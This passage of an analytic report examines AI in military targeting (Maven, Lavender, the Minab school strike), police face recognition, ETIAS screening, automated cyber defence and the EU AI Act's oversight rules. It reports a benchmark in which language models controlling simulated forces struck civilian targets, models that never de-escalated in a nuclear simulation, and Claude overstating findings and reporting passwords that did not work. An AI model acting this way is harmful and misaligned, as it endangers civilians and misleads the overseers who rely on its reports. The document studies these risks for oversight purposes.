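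Legal review also depends on the evidence behind a recommendation. An article in The Cove describes a scenario in which a commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Even if the score is well calibrated, it covers only the target's identification, not the strike's proportionality. The article suggests that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence the officers hold "independent of the AI". Without such evidence, the legal officer can check the recommendation only against the AI's own output.

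### Maven and the twenty-person cell

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, the project's main software, puts nearly every step from detecting a target to striking it on one screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and an analyst reviews the label. The user can then compare nearby aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike before ordering the attack and watching the result. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version in 2024.

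OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test in 2020 at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers from the 18th Airborne Corps agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The best-known claim about Maven comes from the same corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that, in exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. The study is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise. It omits details of the system that Probasco considered inappropriate to publish, so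 outsiders can't check how the corps measured performance. The general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which doesn't measure how often the targets were correct.

A large reduction in staff is plausible without any loss of care. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that had been true of the whole cell in 2003, its 2,000 people would have done the analysis of 60 full-time analysts. Most of the reduction could then have come from moving data automatically, although 20 people would still have to do the analysis of those 60. Army leaders hope to go further and have units make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 would then have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

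CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its only support for this is that people can validate the labels. General Cogbill of the corps gave the system a "C" at a 2024 conference and warned that AI could lead users to the wrong conclusion, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%. Human analysts with the corps have managed about 84% in tests. Software with that record can still be very useful for deciding where to look, as long as a person then checks what it flags.

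### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two systems that recommend targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender proposes people. The most quoted figure for Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count nominations, not strikes. They also compare one day of war with an ordinary year.

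The accusations about Lavender come mainly from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts.

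In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how Lavender's scoring probably works. A classifier normally learns from examples of both categories, here fighters and civilians. Rehak says Lavender uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, which needs only some confirmed fighters and much more data about everyone else, whose status is unknown. The software finds patterns that distinguish the confirmed fighters and scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble them. Turning that score into a probability would require a good estimate of how many of the unlabelled people are fighters, which is part of what the army was trying to find out.

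Resemblance can mislead in at least two ways. According to Fortune's summary, the training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to look for some habits of rescuers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its analysis of military publications described methods that treat shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone or address, as signs of membership in an armed group. Human Rights Watch did not have full access to Lavender's inputs, but if the system does use such signs, the war would have made civilians look more suspicious, because people who flee their homes change addresses and borrow phones.

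Abraham's sources said an internal check found that about one in ten identifications was wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were there by mistake. An officer who checks only that the person is a man can catch a mistake only when the person is a woman.

The army rejects this account. In April 2024 it said it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). The same month, it told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In June it added that analysts had to investigate each of Gospel's suggestions independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval.

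An Israeli military source gave a fuller reply in September 2026, after Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary on Israeli targeting. In JNS's *No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm*, he said that every strike goes through intelligence work, planning, legal review and a commander's authorisation, and can then be reconsidered as new information arrives. He said that the film's anonymous witnesses mostly describe only the intelligence work, and that AI cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target.

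This reply is partly persuasive, because an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would not have seen what lawyers and commanders did afterwards. But planners and commanders mainly decide whether an attack on a person is worthwhile and proportionate, and they normally rely on the intelligence stage for the claim that he is a fighter. The source, who spoke anonymously like Abraham's witnesses, said that lawyers review the intelligence too, but they would catch a wrong name only if they had the time and the raw material to investigate it. He also said that the army cancelled or refused "numerous" strikes because of the risk to civilians. An override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers reject or change, would be much more informative.

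### The thresholds people chose

Later accounts emphasise the standards that commanders set more than the software. According to Opinio Juris, Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reportedly obtained the 37,000 names by widening Lavender's search parameters. Nine months into the war, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued that the degree of certainty an army demands matters more than the model it uses, since a low enough threshold could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate. It also cautioned that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

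The average error rate understates the damage done by lowering the threshold for recommending a target. Suppose that 5% of the names on a list of 10,000 are wrong, and that a lower threshold doubles the list and raises the error rate to 10%. The longer list contains 2,000 mistakes instead of 500, so 15% of the added names are wrong. A commander who is told only that the system is "90% accurate" will not know the error rate among the added names.

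Rehak says that the army set the threshold partly according to how many aircraft and how much ammunition it had available. When it had hit all its initial targets and still had jets ready, it lowered the threshold until the software produced enough new names. If so, the army accepted weaker evidence for a target when it had weapons to spare. The charge is very serious, but Woodcock and Rehak rely on investigative journalism that uses anonymous sources, and have not inspected the system themselves.

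Some of their other figures need more caution. They cite the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems for 850,000 detections between October 2023 and the end of 2025, about 1,000 a day, and Woodcock thinks this suggests that Israel targeted around half of Gaza's population and infrastructure or more. But a system can detect the same vehicle many times, the total also covers Lebanon, and several steps come between a detection and a strike. Rehak also infers at least 1,500 deaths per 100 targets from a reported limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. But the limit was the most officers could accept in one strike, and many strikes may have killed fewer.

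Humans set that limit, and they also chose the reported practice of attacking suspects at night in their family homes, with a program called "Where's Daddy?" helping to time the attacks. In October 2026 the newspaper Haaretz published testimony from former Israeli intelligence personnel, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises. One veteran said that reservists who had never worked in intelligence joined the Targeting Directorate and looked for "the small fry", marking anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook.

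Two veterans also described the strike of 31 October 2023 on the Jabalia refugee camp, which was meant to kill a Hamas commander in a tunnel. Officers did not know which building he was under, so they chose to bring down several occupied ones. The army expected to kill or wound about 100 people, and one veteran later put the death toll at around 250. In this account, people chose the target, estimated the deaths and approved the attack, and AI played no part.

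The Israeli army told The Washington Post, for an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that its AI tools had if anything reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. This could be true of each identification even if the campaign as a whole became deadlier, because commanders had also accepted weaker evidence, less important targets and more civilian deaths. American officials who studied the Israeli approach told the journalist Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the law of war but was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" further than the United States ever had, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026).

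### The air campaign against Iran and the school in Minab

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as saying in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that AI could cut work that took hours or even days to seconds.

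On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its account of how this happened comes from unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The military's intelligence records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed and recorded the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification,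 and Maven included it among the targets it recommended for the first day.

Several checks that might have caught the mistake were weak or absent. The White House wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this target.

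The officials also blamed the way people relied on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators don't know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reports that former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data.

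The evidence supports most of that defence. The wrong classification was older than the war plan, and a list drawn up by hand from the same database could also have included the school. But staff used to spend hours preparing a target list, which gave them a chance to look at a recent picture, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The misplaced trust made this worse, since staff who believe that software has checked the records have less reason to check them again. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff were relying on a check that the software did not perform.

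After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. Such a check might well have found the school, which had its own website. More AI could therefore have prevented this mistake, although staff who know about the check may look even less carefully for the errors it misses.

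In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report does not bind the United States, which has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike.

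The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation, which began in March and had been nearly complete for months when the officials spoke in September. On 23 October, with the report still unpublished, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). It is unclear how much of the report the public will ever see, according to the Los Angeles Times. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell who checked the nomination, how long they had or what Maven showed them.

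### From classifiers to language models and agents

Maven also contains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Analysts use them to question the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. An official at the agency that supplies Maven's vision models told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude for this work because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply theirs.

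According to Military Times, Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The drafts could save lawyers much routine writing, but they could also weaken the lawyers' review, because the ranking and the justification may rest on the same record. If that record lists a school as a naval facility, the software can produce both a high rank and a persuasive legal case for attacking it, and their agreement gives the lawyer no additional evidence that the record is correct.

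In April 2026, Küsters and Conradie wrote in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the Minab school as a target. Later accounts of the investigation do not support this. They trace the mistake to a classification made years before Palantir and Anthropic became partners in 2024. Claude may still have helped to move the site up the list, but no public finding settles whether it did. Küsters and Conradie's warning that language models present wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones is better supported. Checking a paragraph about an enemy's intentions takes an analyst much longer than comparing a yellow box with the picture underneath it.

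The next step is *agents*, language models that carry out several steps by themselves, such as searching a database, running other software and drafting a plan. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" for targeting and battle management, and promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. An earlier project, Thunderforge, uses agents to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wars for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. While soldiers at Fort Liberty had to judge whether one object was a tank, an officer who receives an agent's plan would have to judge dozens of smaller choices the agent made, many of which the plan may not mention.

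### A benchmark of language models in military decisions

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what language models choose when they control the forces directly. In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous nations in a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, every nation chose three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on military targets. Five were strikes on *dual-use* targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Another five were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. A separate program summarised the results for the next turn.

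Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each civilian or dual-use target had a harm score based on the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks on that type of target. A telecoms hub scored 6, a railway station 30 and a residential city 221.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average harm score, early turns to late turns |
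|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 to 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 to 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 to 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and the average harm score of their strikes rose as the conflict went on. The choice of model mattered more than the region. The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini.

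Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. In each simulation, six nations took three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 in total, and even Llama attacked civilian targets in only about 1.4% of them. The strikes were also concentrated in certain simulations. Gemini's average implies 27 civilian strikes in just five simulations, or about five in each, and Llama's also implies about five in each simulation where it attacked civilians. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes they made once they had. Retaliation between six copies of the same model might explain this.

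Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged violence, since half of its options were strikes. The study also had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether officers would have done better. The models were ordinary commercial versions without military training. Their makers have since released much stronger ones, but newer models have not always been more restrained. Küsters and Conradie describe a simulated nuclear crisis in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw.

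In Drinkall's simulations, the model's choices led to strikes without human approval. If an officer had needed to approve them, the same choices would have been recommendations, and an officer who read "refugee camp" on the screen would have found it easy to reject the target. The officers who approved the Minab strike had a harder decision because their records listed the school as a military facility.

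## Police, border and cyber defence systems

Police officers who use face recognition are in a similar position to analysts who use Maven. Software compares someone with a list and proposes a match, and a person decides whether to act on it. An officer on the street has the great advantage of being able to walk up to the person and ask who they are. Detectives who receive a name from a database search don't have the person in front of them, and the wrongful arrests described below all began with such a search.

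### The match score, the alert and the officer's check

In live face recognition, cameras film a street and software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it. The software compares this template with those of everyone on a watchlist. Each comparison gives a match score, which measures how similar the two faces are, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert.

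According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the Metropolitan Police use a facial recognition watchlist of about 17,000 people, compiled mainly from custody photographs. When the system flags a match, an officer in a van receives an alert and colleagues nearby approach the person. During one deployment in Victoria, officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

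Wanted people are rare in a crowd, as guns are in schools, so even an accurate system can raise many false alerts. Suppose 50,000 faces pass the camera and 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of those 10 and falsely flags 1 in 6,000 of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 49,990 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 8

Suppose ten wanted people pass a facial recognition camera in one day. The system flags nine of them and misses one, but it also flags eight innocent people. Only about half of its 17 alerts are correct, although it is wrong about very few of the faces it scans. If none of the ten had passed that day, it would still have produced about eight alerts, all of them false. Officers who stop everyone the system flags will stop those eight innocent people, so much depends on how carefully they compare the pictures first.

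The assumed rates are close to the results of a 2023 test at one common setting, with a watchlist of 10,000. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police ran the test with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the watchlist's length, because a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

### What happened on the street

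Recent deployments have produced far fewer false alerts than the example. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's lead for face recognition, told Reuters that the system raised 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. In Western Australia, a 2026 police trial scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

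| Deployment | False alerts per face scanned | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 in 6,000 | About 48% |
| Metropolitan Police | About 1 in 300,000 | Total alerts not given |
| Western Australia | About 1 in 113,000 | 4% |
| British Transport Police | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

Police forces usually quote the first of these rates, which makes the station pilot look as accurate as the Met. The second rate matters more to someone an officer has just stopped. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the station figures "laughable". The figures could mean that the system missed wanted people, or that nobody on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were running.

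A higher threshold reduces false alerts but causes more misses, and the public records don't show how many wanted people the cameras miss. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the watchlist size, alerts, arrests and faces seen for each deployment, but not how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected. For 12 December 2025, the register lists 15 alerts and one arrest. It counts two of the alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never spoke to the person. A week later, seven of 14 correct alerts led to no action.

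The Metropolitan Police (Met) credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). Chiswick says that no false alert has led to an arrest, but one can still lead to a stop. A community worker whom the system had wrongly identified joined Big Brother Watch in a court challenge. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2026 and ruled the Met's use of the technology lawful.

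Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to black people. If the share was half and the system treated everyone alike, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about once in 18 times. If it was a fifth, the figure would be less than once in 10,000 times. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce the imbalance without any fault in the software, but officers would still be stopping innocent black passers-by.

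### Database searches and wrongful arrests

In a retrospective search, police start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, and software looks for similar faces in a database. British police make more than 25,000 such searches a month, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

Checking a facial recognition match by eye is less useful than it seems, because the software has already picked the people who look most like the suspect. Suppose one person in a million resembles a burglar closely enough to fool a detective. A database of ten million faces will contain about ten such people, even if the burglar is not in it. If a detective agrees that the top candidate looks like the man in the footage, that is only weak evidence that the candidate committed the burglary.

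Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after facial recognition software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, where he said he had never been. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in Maryland, a state her lawyers said she had never visited. By April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted fourteen publicly known cases, including hers, in which US police wrongfully arrested someone because of a false match, according to Eurasia Review. The true number may be higher, because defendants don't always learn that police used the software.

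Police rules often forbid arrests based solely on a face recognition match. In Detroit, for example, a match can provide only a lead. The city adopted its first policy on face recognition in 2019, but in 2023 its officers held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in a cell for 11 hours after a false match. Detroit has had three such cases, and all three victims are black, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026).

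A 2024 legal settlement required Detroit police to have independent evidence, in addition to a facial recognition lead, before seeking a warrant. The department's facial recognition searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead. Detectives may have run fewer searches because they now had to do the rest of the investigation, or because the lawsuits had made the department cautious. Some other forces have not learned from Detroit. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida who treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

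Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence would still connect the person to the offence without the algorithm's suggestion. The Cove would have a military legal officer ask nearly the same question about a target. In Choudhury's case, a phone record placing him in Milton Keynes would have counted as such evidence, but a second officer's opinion that he looked like the burglar would not.

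British police forces also seem to control live cameras better than database searches. The UK's data protection regulator audited Greater Manchester Police and found "reasonable" assurance of compliance for live facial recognition but only "limited" assurance for retrospective use, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. The force lacked a policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

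### ETIAS and the applications nobody reads

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will screen visitors from 59 visa-free countries before they travel, divides decisions between software and officials. The software will compare each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist, and a set of "risk indicators" meant to identify people who pose a security, migration or health risk. If nothing matches, the system will grant the authorisation automatically. Otherwise, officials will examine the application and a national unit will approve or refuse it, according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*.

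Officials expect ETIAS to approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes, leaving 3% for people to review, according to the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC's *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*). Only a person can refuse an application, which protects travellers from automatic refusal. However, nobody reviews the automatic approvals, including any where the software has missed something.

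Suppose a million people apply, 200 of them should be refused, and the software flags 30,000 applications, including 150 of the 200. Even if the officials who review the flagged applications make no mistakes, the other 50 people are authorised automatically within minutes. The officials' records contain 150 refusals and 29,850 approvals, but nothing about the 50. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen automatic approvals would find, on average, about 0.5 of the 50 cases. Border guards still check travellers on arrival, but they may have no more information than ETIAS had.

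The choice of risk indicators therefore matters more than how carefully reviewers work. An independent board, whose members include Frontex's fundamental rights office and the EU's data protection authorities, advises on the screening rules. It has warned against using nationality or city of residence, because they can stand in for race. It gives the example of a traveller from Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American.

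ETIAS is not yet running. In August 2026 The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the official website no longer listed a start in the last quarter of the year. The Commission has not confirmed a new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

### What the Court of Justice demands of human review

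The EU already screens air passengers in a similar way. Airlines send booking details, called passenger name records, to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with databases and preset criteria, and an official must review every hit "by non-automated means". In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether this system violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

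The Court upheld the system but interpreted the law behind it narrowly. It found that the software had produced a fairly substantial number of false positives in 2018 and 2019. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) puts the figure at five out of every six people flagged. The Court therefore held that the whole system's suitability depends essentially on the human check working properly, and set conditions for it, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) summarises:

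- Governments must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that officials in the same unit treat similar hits alike.
- Reviewers need objective criteria for deciding whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software has discriminated.
- People whom the system flags must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that they can decide whether to go to court.
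- A judge must be able to examine the evidence, the criteria and the program. So must the person concerned, except where state security is at risk.

These conditions are stricter than a rule that a human must approve the result. An official who clicked "confirm" on every hit would satisfy such a rule but not the second condition. The Court was protecting passengers from wrongful suspicion, so the conditions apply only to hits and do not help identify people the software missed.

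The Court also held that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. One reason, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by Lexxion, was that nobody may be able to tell why such a program produced a particular hit. An official who can't find out why the software flagged a passenger has nothing specific to check.

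Some lawyers read this passage as a ban on machine learning in practice, while Verfassungsblog (2023) calls it ambiguous and interprets it as allowing machine learning under very strict conditions. The wording supports the second reading, since a classifier that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria. But the Court's concern about opacity also applies to a frozen classifier if nobody can explain its scores.

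The dispute matters for ETIAS because eu-LISA, the agency that builds the system, has said that it will permit AI in it. According to Statewatch, eu-LISA envisages in a report that AI tools would handle the whole process of identifying someone as a risk. The 2022 judgment rests on fundamental rights that all EU law must respect, so a similar challenge would probably follow, even though the judgment does not cover ETIAS directly. The organisation that brought the passenger data case is already challenging Belgium's broad definition of a security risk under ETIAS.

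### Cyber defence acts first

Network defenders let machines act without approval far more often than police do. Three responses are common:

| Response | What the software does | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Refuses connections, emails or files that look like part of an attack | A customer can't reach a website, or an invoice never arrives |
| Suspending an account | Logs a user out and refuses new logins | An employee can't work until someone restores access |
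| Isolating a machine | Cuts a computer off from the rest of the network | An hour's work on a laptop, or a whole ward's patient records on a hospital server |

Blocking is almost always automatic, because no team could approve each refused connection. Many organisations also let software suspend accounts and isolate ordinary machines. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can do both by itself when it detects an attack in progress.

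Speed is one reason to automate cyber defence. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to others, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. A night shift could partly address the average case, since an analyst on duty can often respond within 48 minutes, but nobody can investigate an alert in 51 seconds.

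The other reason is that defenders can usually reverse these actions, unlike a missile strike. The threshold rule from the school gun detector shows how much this matters. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs €200 and ignoring a real attack on it costs €200,000, the software should isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.1%. If wrongly isolating a server costs €100,000 and ignoring an attack still costs €200,000, the threshold rises to 33%. It makes sense to automate the decision for the laptop and ask a person about the server.

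This calculation treats each mistake separately, but software can repeat one mistake on every machine it protects. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook an essential Windows file for a virus, and computers around the world began restarting repeatedly. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The CrowdStrike failure was a software fault, not a mistaken response to an alert, but it shows the risk of making an automatic change on every machine at once. Attackers can also provoke automatic responses, for instance by entering wrong passwords until the system locks real users out.

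AI agents built on language models are now taking over some of the investigation that comes before a response. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding technical data or wording reports, and kept the important decisions for themselves. An agent can change that division of labour even without permission to block or isolate anything. In March 2025 Microsoft announced an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report, closes those it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to analysts. If it closes a report of a real attack, the analysts may never see it, as with an ETIAS application that the system wrongly approves.

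Attackers use agents too. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. This strengthens the case for fast defences. But Claude also overstated its findings and reported obtaining passwords that did not work. A defensive agent that made similar mistakes could shut down healthy machines in response to an intrusion that had not happened.

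### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rule on human oversight in any of these fields. It classes many police, border and biometric systems as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

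- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, has an extra safeguard. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This could help if the two work separately. If each reviewer would accept a quarter of false matches and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 16. But when a false match is a very close lookalike, both are likely to make the same mistake.

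The two-person check does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although their mistakes can lead to someone being detained. The European Commission's examples of remote biometric identification include a broadcaster searching its archive for public figures, so a broadcaster could need two people to confirm a celebrity's identity while an exempt police force needs only one to confirm a suspect's. Where the check does apply, the text reproduced by DATUREX includes a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) that allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic logs of their checks could be enough.

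The Act controls live face recognition more through a ban than through oversight. Police may not use it in public places unless national law permits exceptions, such as searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or investigating certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can ask for approval up to 24 hours later, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. London's routine deployments would be very hard to fit within these limits, but Britain is no longer in the EU.

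The Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them, so it does not cover the weapons or targeting software in the earlier sections. The word "exclusively" should keep a system within the Act if police also use it for ordinary crime, but Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to separate. Most cyber defence also falls outside Article 14. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines do not count AI used solely for cybersecurity as a high-risk component of critical infrastructure. The Pentagon's weapons directive exempts cyber capabilities too, so cyber defence systems, which act most freely without human approval, are subject to the fewest rules on it.

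Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for police, border and biometric systems. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, large EU databases such as ETIAS have until 31 December 2030 if they are in service before 2 August 2027. ETIAS could lose this extra time if it enters service later.

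The EU blamed the postponement partly on delays in writing technical standards, which are supposed to set out what compliance involves for companies. Oversight is especially hard to standardise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has settled when oversight counts as "effective", or how to tell whether overseers recognise their own automation bias. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works and that officers have attended a course on automation bias, but these checks would not show how many false matches those officers reject.

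## How well people check a machine's advice

People who review a machine's recommendations can be too ready to accept wrong advice (automation bias) or to reject correct advice (algorithm aversion).

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an officer fires at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled a missile. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a driver does not brake because the car's software has missed the lorry ahead.

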